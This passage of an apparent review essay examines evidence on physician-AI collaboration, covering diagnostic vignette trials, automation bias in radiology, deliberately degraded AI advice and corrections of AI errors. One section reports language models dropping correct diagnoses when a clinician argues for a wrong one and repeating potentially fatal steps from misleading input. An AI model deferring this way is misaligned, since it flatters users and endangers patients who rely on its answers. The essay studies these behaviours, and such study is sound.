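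Only about 10% of the results came from creation tasks, and their average gain could be due to chance. The difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant, though, and medicine involves a lot of writing. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85% of the AI drafts revised by physicians scored 4 or more, compared with 65% of explanations written by physicians alone and 53% of those written by AI alone. The study was small, took place at one hospital and used invented scenarios. Still, doctors can keep the good parts of a draft and fix the rest, which they usually can't do with a diagnosis they disagree with, because they have to choose one answer or the other.

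In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average was +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. The analysis therefore provides almost no evidence for or against the proposal to divide the work between doctors and AI.

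### Pooled results from medicine

The JAMA essay's other pooled source is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physician-AI teams did no better than AI alone. This result, measured against AI alone, is less negative than that of the 106 experiments. If the team only matches the AI, a physician's review takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy, and a hospital could reasonably keep it for the sake of responsibility. If the team does worse than the AI, the physician's review makes decisions worse.

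*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered only LLMs and focused mainly on augmentation. Its search, which ran up to June 2025, found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with an LLM scored 4.9 percentage points higher than those without. But the prediction interval, where a further study's result would probably fall, ran from −32 to +41 points, so an average from this few studies gives hardly any guidance about the result at another hospital. Clinical documents improved in quality with LLMs, though factual error rates stayed at roughly 26% to 36%. In studies with all three conditions, clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

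Reviewers of this literature can reach opposite conclusions because they judge success by different standards. Strong, Rogers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, examined 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* argues that clinicians and AI together can outperform either alone, and cites, among other examples, a study in which AI drafts made chest X-ray reporting faster and more sensitive. Those gains are over unaided radiologists, not necessarily over the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI is more accurate than people, they can beat their own unaided score by accepting its every recommendation. In that case, the only reasons to involve them are legal and ethical.

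### The trial behind the 92%

The best-known medical figures in this debate come from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023 they recruited 50 American physicians, nearly all internists and about half still in training. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT Plus, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4, along with their usual references. The others had only their usual references. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients.

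For each case, the physicians wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders then marked each answer without knowing which group had written it. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points (interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial does not prove that GPT-4 made no difference.

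The researchers also gave GPT-4 each of the six cases three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score on those 18 answers was 92%. That was 16 percentage points higher than the score of physicians working without the model, but the confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

These percentages are shares of the 19 marks available, though they are often mistaken for the share of diagnoses that were right. Fifteen marks were for the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, and four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps. A gap of 16 percentage points is about three marks, and a physician could diagnose the patient correctly, order the right test and still lose that many by writing down thin reasons. A model that writes fluent, complete answers in seconds has an advantage on a test like this. Written reasoning matters to some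 extent because colleagues use it, but losing marks for it does not necessarily mean worse treatment.

The trial also did not test how well physicians check AI answers. The 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 wrote their own prompts and were never shown the answers that scored 92%, so they cannot have rejected them. Some of the gap may come from physicians overriding good advice, and some from never having obtained it. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test any of the proposed explanations. The catch rate and the false override rate are therefore unknown, and the trial cannot show that physicians reviewing a finished AI answer would lower its score from 92% to 76%.

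### Decisions about management

A later trial by Goh's group tested management decisions, which involve treatment and risk as well as diagnosis. According to the summary in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five vignettes with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, but they did not outperform GPT-4 alone. Access to the same model improved physicians' scores in this trial but not measurably in the earlier one. The difference could come from the task, the information provided or the marking, and two trials are too few to tell which.

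In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors change their minds after getting AI advice. Fifty physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient in his or her sixties who had felt tired and breathless after a walk, and saw a heart tracing. They answered four multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw or asked for GPT-4's advice and could then revise their answer.

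Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct answer to the first question, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most wanted a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have had the patient come back in a week. After the physicians saw the advice, average scores over the four questions rose from 47% to 65% among those who had watched a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who had watched a Black woman. The physicians were willing to change their answers, but because the advice was good, the study doesn't show how many of the AI's errors they would have caught.

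The comparison was also uneven. GPT-4 could not read images at the time, so it received a written summary stating that the tracing was abnormal. Some physicians, who had to spot this subtle change themselves, missed it. Goh and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the patient's risk score would have been in the same category either way.

### Changing how doctors and AI work together

Some of the researchers behind the 2024 diagnostic trial suspected that the design of the collaboration was at fault. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025 preprint; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) reports a trial in which 70 physicians worked with a customised GPT-4 on the same six vignettes, marked under the same scheme. The program assessed each case itself without waiting for questions, then wrote a commentary on where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's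 assessment.

Twenty-seven physicians pasted the case into the program at the start. The other 43 answered first with their usual references, then pasted in the case along with their answers and decided whether to revise them. The first group scored 85% on average and the second scored 82%, up from 75% before it used the AI. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. However, the first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the marking closest to what would happen to a patient.

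The AI alone scored between 87% and 90% on 30 answers, depending on the summary used. This was not significantly better than physicians with AI, but with so few answers the trial could have missed a real difference. The gap between AI alone and physicians with AI was between 2 and 8 points, down from 16 in the earlier trial. The AI's score had barely changed, so a better model cannot explain the improvement. The new design might explain it, but the physicians were also more used to chatbots, with 39% using them every week compared with 16% in the earlier trial. Those who answered first also got a second look at each case, which can improve an answer even without advice.

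After consulting the program as a second opinion, physicians improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12, nearly always by a single mark.

The trial also exposed a problem with the common advice that doctors should commit to an answer first to avoid being influenced by the AI. The AI may then be influenced by the doctor. The researchers had told the program to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently did not always do so. In a sample of 29 cases where the AI went second, its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. A similar comparison gave 3% when the AI went first. If the doctor is wrong, a second opinion that copies the first is worse than useless because it looks like confirmation. A hospital could avoid this by having software send the case to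 the model without the doctor's answer and compare the two answers afterwards.

Although physicians' input can mislead a model, it improved generative AI models' performance on complex cases, according to the title of a 2025 paper by Lam and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* (cited in *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*). A doctor's opinion presumably helps only when it contains something the model would have missed.

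In other recent experiments, physicians also did better with AI than without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians held consultations instead of reading prepared cases. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* reports average scores of 29.0 for physicians, 33.6 for physicians with AI and 33.8 for AI alone, though from only five cases. The last two scores are nearly equal, so they do not support the claim that physicians worsen the AI's results or the claim that they improve them.

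### Why radiologists misuse good predictions

Medical images allow a cleaner test of how people use advice, because the AI and the radiologist can both give a probability. Nikhil Agarwal, an economist at MIT, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, ran such an experiment with colleagues. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises Rajpurkar's account of the experiment, in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was better than 78% of them at ranking diseased images above healthy ones, and better than 90% on a measure of how close stated probabilities were to the truth. Yet giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average.

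Rajpurkar attributes this to automation neglect, which means giving an AI's output too little weight without rejecting it outright. A radiologist who thinks disease has a 20% chance and sees an AI estimate of 80% might settle on 35% when 70% would be justified. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. Amin and colleagues use their model to warn about this kind of double-counting. In Agarwal and colleagues' research, radiologists did better when they received the patient's clinical history. The history gave them useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it poorly with the AI's prediction.

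The average also concealed differences between cases. AI help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposes having the AI read the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This is one of the few proposals for dividing the work that is based on measured errors. It works only if the AI's confidence is reliable, particularly for unusual patients, because nobody would check the image if the AI were confident but wrong.

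### The emergency-department comparison

Part of the 2026 *Science* study that Peter Brodeur co-led used records of real patients at a Boston emergency department rather than vignettes. OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, produced better diagnoses than attending physicians who read the same records. Using real records partly answers the complaint that test cases are too tidy, but staff had already questioned and examined the patients and written down their findings, so people still supplied the model's input. The comparison also had no condition in which physicians used o1, so it tested whether AI can outdiagnose a physician but not whether a physician's check helps. A co-author quoted in Dose of AI's *The proof problem* (2026) called it an open question how to introduce the technology into clinics in ways that "actually improve care".

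### From these experiments to removing the physician

"AI alone" is a slightly misleading name for what these experiments tested. In the diagnostic trial, physicians had summarised the cases, and the researchers chose six out of 105, leaving out the simplest and the rarest. They also refined GPT-4's prompt beforehand. Goh and colleagues write that their results do not justify using LLMs for diagnosis without a physician's oversight, because the trial did not test interviewing patients or collecting data. Prompting is the easier problem to solve, since a hospital can write a good prompt once and build it into its software, so a physician's poor prompting is a weak reason to keep the physician. Someone or something still has to get the facts from the patient, and trials with lay users show how this can go wrong when patients give the AI the facts themselves.

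Vignettes also give the doctor and the AI exactly the same information. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves the doctor no private information on which to base an override, so these experiments probably understate how useful a doctor's check could be on a real ward. It is hard to say by how much, because doctors on a ward also form misleading impressions, and Grove's clinicians got no advantage from having interviews.

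Excluding simple cases also made the physicians' errors more frequent than they would be in an ordinary clinic, where the physicians and the AI would both be right about most patients and each would have fewer chances to improve or worsen the other's answers. Published cases may also have been in a model's training data. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* used the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s public image quiz and acknowledges this risk, though GPT-4 made enough mistakes on the quiz to suggest that it had not memorised the answers. Goh and colleagues avoided the risk by using cases that had never been public.

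Many participants had little experience with LLMs. In the diagnostic trial, 14 of the 50 physicians had used one once or never. Those who used one at least monthly scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, but the interval ran from −7 to 16, so it is unclear whether experience mattered. BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also notes that many participants were inexperienced, and lists both retraining and replacement among the options to study. If the problem is unfamiliarity, it will shrink as doctors get used to these programs, and a hospital that removed doctors because of a 2023 trial would have relied on outdated results.

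The models are also out of date. The trials by Goh's group and Everett's all used versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced several times, and even o1 is no longer current. Newer models are generally more capable, while physicians have not changed much, which strengthens the case for AI alone over physicians alone. Newer models could make a physician's check more or less valuable. By the error formula, the same reviewer is more likely to do harm when the model is more accurate. But physicians who accept most of the model's advice will improve along with it, and a model that explained its doubts clearly could make its errors easier to spot. Updates also don't help with every case. When Goh and colleagues repeated the chest-pain prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department, the mistake most of the physicians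 had made. A doctor who had learned to trust its answer in 2023 would have had no warning that it had become less reliable on this case.

None of these experiments involved treating patients, and their average scores do not measure how much harm the errors would have done. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that keeping people in a high-stakes process may be worthwhile if they prevent rare, very serious errors, even where AI is more accurate on average. The vignette trials cannot test this because six cases are too few to include many such errors. Everett and colleagues found that AI reduced the number of very low scores among physicians, which is a reason to give physicians AI but does not show whether physicians would prevent the AI's worst mistakes.

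### What a single session misses

Most of these physicians worked with the AI for about an hour, but a hospital needs to know how they would behave after a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

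They separate four effects. The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when someone first gets the algorithm's help. The habituation effect is the difference between having had that help on every case so far and getting it for the first time now. Together these make up the global effect, which compares constant use with no use. The skilling effect compares people who lose the algorithm after relying on it with people who never had it.

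Suppose that doctors without an algorithm consistently decide correctly in 70% of cases, and that doctors using one for the first time reach 78%. The immediate effect is 8 percentage points. After a year of use, doctors have stopped questioning the algorithm and reach only 74%, so the habituation effect is −4 points and the global effect is 4 points. If the system then breaks down and they reach only 65% without it, the skilling effect is −5 points. A one-hour trial would measure an effect close to 8 points.

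Repeated use could also help. Wang and Baiocchi model three patterns: growing automation bias, growing alert fatigue (ignoring warnings because there are too many) and gradual calibration, in which people learn when the algorithm deserves trust. Only calibration would improve the human check over time. The experiments with doctors described here cannot distinguish these patterns. A common alternative, giving the same doctor help on randomly chosen cases, doesn't solve the problem, because what the doctor learns from the assisted cases affects the unassisted ones. Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning some people to use the algorithm throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at staggered times. Their formal results apply to algorithms that stay fixed and give a single recommendation. Chatbots meet neither condition, although using them could change behaviour in the same ways.

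Some indirect evidence suggests that learning matters. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback showed somewhat more synergy. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with positive synergy when people also received feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so the feedback may not be the cause. If it is, the effect in hospitals will depend on how often doctors find out what happened to their patients, and an emergency doctor who sends somebody home may never hear whether the diagnosis was right.

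## Experiments that give clinicians or AI wrong information

To measure how often people catch an AI's errors, researchers have to supply wrong outputs on purpose or find out afterwards which outputs were wrong. Some researchers also give an AI a clinician's mistaken opinion and record how its answer changes.

### A heart-sound program that gets steadily worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 people classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and only 11 were experienced doctors. The instructions said the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that they got worse. Nine of the first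 ten recommendations were right, then six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

The participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught an average of 58% of the wrong recommendations in that block. Random guessing would have scored about 50%.

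In the first block, participants scored 81%, below the 90% they would have scored by accepting all ten recommendations, one of which was wrong. They therefore rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the wrong one.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two criteria for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone, which holds when e·s > (1 − e)·f. The second is that the two together are at least as accurate as the person alone. In the first block, the participants failed the first criterion because they lowered a good system's performance. In the other three blocks, they met the first criterion by rejecting some of the bad advice, but failed the second because they would have been more accurate without the AI.

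The first criterion is very easy to meet when the AI is poor. In the last block, one rejection in ten was enough. The first criterion is the right test for a hospital deciding whether to remove the reviewer, and the second for one deciding whether to use the AI at all. There is less evidence on the second criterion, because only half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer.

Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much, and sooner. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, confidence in that first answer declined even though its accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest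 that the advertised 96% led people to blame themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

The participants did not learn during the experiment which answers were right, so their main warning was a growing number of disagreements with the AI. For example, a doctor who classifies 75% of recordings correctly unaided would disagree on about three recordings in ten with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and on seven or eight in ten with an AI that is always wrong. A doctor with a queue of patients may not keep count, but software could. Schlicker and colleagues, like Gaube and colleagues, recommend monitoring across many cases.

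### Asking for a judgement first

The experiment also randomly assigned half of the participants to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, after which they could revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. The researchers expected the first group to catch more errors, but overall it did no better, and in the last block it did worse, with 52% right against 65%. In that block, the first group's unaided answers had been more accurate than their final ones, so many of them had abandoned a right answer for a wrong recommendation. The block had only ten recordings and included the mismatched pictures, so this result is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it does count against treating the practice as a reliable safeguard.

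By contrast, the knee radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' data mostly kept their first answers. One possible reason is that they were surer to begin with. Schlicker's participants rated their own skill with a stethoscope as middling on average, and almost half reported no professional experience.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and then reassessed. Those who changed a rating gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they did so because they trusted the AI. The AI could therefore make a resident more confident in a reading without prompting another look at the image.

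Asking for the clinician's judgement first is still useful because it gives the hospital a record of what the clinician thought independently, which is needed to count disagreements. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes more time per patient.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how often radiologists with different levels of experience caught wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next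 40 were wrong.

AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right and when they were wrong. The first two columns of rates below follow directly from those figures, and the other columns apply the error formula to them.

| Radiologists | Catch rate | False override rate | Break-even AI error | Error after review, AI wrong 30% of the time | Error after review, AI wrong 5% of the time |
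|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 51% | 38% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| Very experienced | 46% | 18% | 28% | 29% | 20% |

Researchers usually cite this experiment as evidence of automation bias, and the radiologists' low rates of catching wrong suggestions support that. But the radiologists also departed from nearly one in five correct suggestions. Only the very experienced group would have improved on an AI that was wrong 30% of the time, and only slightly. If the same rates held with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, all three groups would have done much worse than the AI alone. Some of the departures from correct suggestions may have been small, since BI-RADS has several categories and two radiologists can reasonably differ by one step.

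The experiment compares mammograms with correct AI suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones. It does not compare reading with AI to reading without it, so it cannot show how many errors the suggestions caused. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions might have been hard to rate even without them.

More experienced radiologists were less biased by the suggested ratings, particularly when those ratings were too high. In those cases, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. In a screening programme, a rating that is too high can lead to further tests for a healthy woman.

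*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways. In some scans with no aneurysm, the AI had marked a harmless feature as one. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had too few readers to prove that false marks don't mislead experts, and experience made no detectable difference in Schlicker's experiment.

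An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If the readers paid less attention because they relied on the AI, counting the wrong prompts they rejected would not reveal it, because the AI gave no prompts for these cancers.

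Training is the usual remedy, but there is little evidence for it. The same review describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, could consult a language model on six vignettes. The half who received advice with serious errors in three of the six cases reasoned less accurately than the half who received unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors. The review also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that part of the problem is how doctors take advice in general.

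### Errors that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor and an AI can reach the same wrong diagnosis independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* helps to distinguish these cases from ones where the AI unduly influenced the doctor. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant followed the conversation and generated possible diagnoses. The assistant showed the physicians these diagnoses in 140 consultations and hid them in the other 120.

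The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Physicians who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for physicians who could not see it. After adjustment the rates were 56% and 39%, and the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (interval −3 to 37). If the difference is real, more than two thirds of the matching errors among physicians who saw the suggestion would have happened without it.

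When the suggestion was right, physicians who saw it agreed with it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%), compared with 47 of 73 (64%) for those who did not see it. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong. The numbers are small, but there was no sign that physicians could tell good suggestions from bad. Physicians who saw the suggestions still did better overall, because the suggestions were right more often than not.

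AI help appeared to add 44 points to accuracy on the hardest quarter of cases and to subtract 8 points on the easiest quarter. The design probably exaggerates this contrast, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that the unassisted physicians often got wrong. A case they missed through bad luck therefore counted as hard, and the assisted physicians would look better on it even if the assistant were useless. The reverse applies to easy cases. The unassisted physicians also could not look anything up, which favoured the assistant. One author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

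### Evidence that contradicts the AI

Unlike participants in the heart-sound experiment and these consultations, the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) immediately learned how their decisions turned out. In two online experiments, 223 physicians in total treated invented patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the 60 patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

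| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 70 out of 100 | 68 out of 100 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51 out of 100 | 47 out of 100 |
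| Correct judgement for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the patients with the unfavourable label, and their attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug. In the second, they gave a useless drug to most of the patients with the favourable label and concluded that it worked.

The physicians' choices helped hide the error. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients but only 17 of the others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would have recovered. The label would have appeared to predict recovery, although the gap arose because more patients in the first group received the drug. To discover the error, a physician would have had to compare only the treated patients in each group, or treat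 both groups alike for a while. In hospitals, an algorithm that influences who gets treated can distort the evidence about its own accuracy in the same way.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Sixty patients is a small sample, but bad luck would have misled some physicians in each direction, so it cannot explain the average gap. The AI's label accounts for the 20-point difference between the groups, but it probably contributed less to the belief that a useless drug worked, since people commonly overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway.

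The feedback in these experiments was complete and instant, and it was still not enough.

### How far these catch rates apply to hospitals

These experiments contain far more errors than a hospital should expect from a system it has approved. The invented mammography AI was wrong in 30% of test cases, and the heart-sound program's error rate reached 100% by the end. Multiplying the drop in accuracy by the number of scans in a real screening programme would therefore greatly overstate the harm. It is less clear that the experiments understate the share of errors people catch, because frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious. A radiologist who has seen 2,000 correct suggestions in a row may be less likely to catch the next wrong one than a participant who has seen ten.

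The tools were also often fake, and participants in the heart-sound and mammography experiments had no experience with them and no chance to learn where they tend to fail. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that systems display their uncertainty, and Dratsch recommends showing confidence levels. A good display might help users catch more errors, if the system's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

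Several conditions would make checking harder in practice. Schlicker's participants worked in a quiet room with good headphones, and they could replay each recording as often as they liked and take a break halfway through. Doctors on a ward are often tired, interrupted and short of time, and they may have lost some skill after years of relying on a system. But mistakes in the experiment could not harm a patient, so participants may have taken less care than they would at work. *Do as AI say*, an earlier study of advice to physicians, similarly notes that its web-based cases carried no real risk and left out the conversations in which doctors discuss a patient.

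As in the vignette trials, participants also had less information than a clinician at the bedside. Schlicker's participants could not examine the patient or see vital signs, and the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* had only the AI's label and the recoveries. The results therefore apply best to people who check an algorithm remotely, using the same data.

### A clinician's opinion can change the AI's answer

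The person who describes a case to an AI often has an opinion about it, which can introduce an error even if nobody checks the output. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how such opinions affect 21 configurations of eight language models, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model worked first from the case alone, then from the case and a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps, with an instruction to do its own analysis. The researchers wrote these lists in two versions. The expert version contained the right diagnosis, and the misleading version left it out and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take.

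The models included the right diagnosis more often with the expert version, by 20.4 percentage points on average, and less often with the misleading version, by 5.4 points. All 21 configurations improved with expert input, and 14 got significantly worse with misleading input. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got worse by the most, 29.8 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

The gain in these averages matters less to a clinician than the loss, even though the averages seem to favour sharing an opinion, including for a clinician who is often wrong. The expert list already contained the right diagnosis, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement came from copying. When a model repeats a diagnosis the clinician already has, the clinician gains little beyond reassurance. Clinicians most need the model's help when they have missed the diagnosis, and a misleading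 list makes the model less likely to find it.

The models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians had graded each misleading next step by how much harm it could do. Over 20 runs per case, the average model repeated, at least once, 41% of the steps that could cause severe harm and 32% of those that could cause death. Only 10% of the severe steps and 5% of the potentially fatal ones appeared in more than half of the runs. A hospital could therefore filter out many of these steps by running the model several times and keeping only the steps that appear in most runs, but in the experiment this also removed about a fifth of the experts' helpful steps.

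Admitting doubt also helped. When the researchers added a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input, three models they tested recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of expert lists. They also repeated mildly and moderately harmful advice less often. The effect on potentially fatal advice was less reliable, with no consistent improvement for OpenAI's GPT-5.

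Lopez and colleagues then had the simulated clinician argue with the model's diagnosis. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it switched every time. When it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, it switched 97% of the time, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. GPT-5 switched less often when the researchers turned on its extended reasoning. It accepted only about 27% of correct challenges and 6% or 7% of incorrect ones, so its agreement was some evidence that the clinician was right. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a right answer 74% of the time when the clinician merely asserted the wrong one and 43% of the time when the clinician gave reasons.

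Lopez and colleagues recommend getting a compliant model's answer before telling it the clinician's. They suggest treating a stubborn model as a separate second opinion instead of debating with it. Their clinicians were simulated, so the experiment shows how models respond to a wrong opinion but doesn't measure how often real clinicians give one. How much a model defers to a clinician may also change with its next version, so a hospital would have to measure it again after each update.

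### What a correction needs to contain

A doctor who disagrees with a program's single answer can do something else. But when a system manages a patient over several days, its next decision depends on how it responded to the doctor's correction. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 real hospital admissions and teaching cases in stages, so that each AI system saw only the information available at that point. Physicians then rated a sample of the decisions for potential harm.

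In cases from a Chinese cardiology department, 55% of the runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis had included at least one earlier decision with potential for moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was leaving out something urgent. Such omissions are hard to catch for a reviewer whose job is to approve or reject what appears on the screen.

The researchers next went back to the first error in each run and continued from there in four ways. They gave the system no feedback, a bare rejection with a request to reconsider, or an explained correction in either a structured format or ordinary prose. The explained corrections stated the problem, the right action and the reason for it. The main comparison was between the bare rejection and the structured correction, across 150 errors that physicians assessed.

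| Result | Bare rejection | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next stage | 25% | 74% |
| Error resolved, and the next decision defensible and safe | 15% | 56% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages | 20% | 30% |

Corrections in ordinary prose resolved 73% of the errors, so the format made no real difference. The content did matter, because a system told only that its decision was unacceptable usually failed to identify the reason.

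But explained corrections were followed by more new problems than bare rejections were. The difference was about 10 points, with an interval from 2 to 19, so its size is uncertain. Few corrections introduced a risk themselves. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following the corrections after the facts had changed. For example, a doctor might rightly tell a system on Monday to start a blood thinner, and the system might still recommend it on Tuesday after a test has shown bleeding. The ratings are also uncertain. In a pilot, ten annotators with clinical training rated the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly better than chance on which could cause at least moderate harm. None of the decisions affected a real patient.

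The 74% also applies only when somebody has noticed the error and knows the right answer. If a clinician noticed half of the errors and explained each one as well as in the study, the system would resolve about 37% of them. The study did not include mistaken corrections of decisions that were already right, and Lopez and colleagues found that some models readily accept those. Writing a useful correction also requires a clinician to review the evidence, decide what should happen and explain why, which is most of the work that the system was supposed to save.

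## Patients and parents between the AI and the decision

Doctors and medical students took part in most of the experiments described so far. At home, a patient has to describe the symptoms to an AI, judge its answer and act on it, usually without any medical training. When the patient is a small child, a parent does all of this.

### The argument applied to parents

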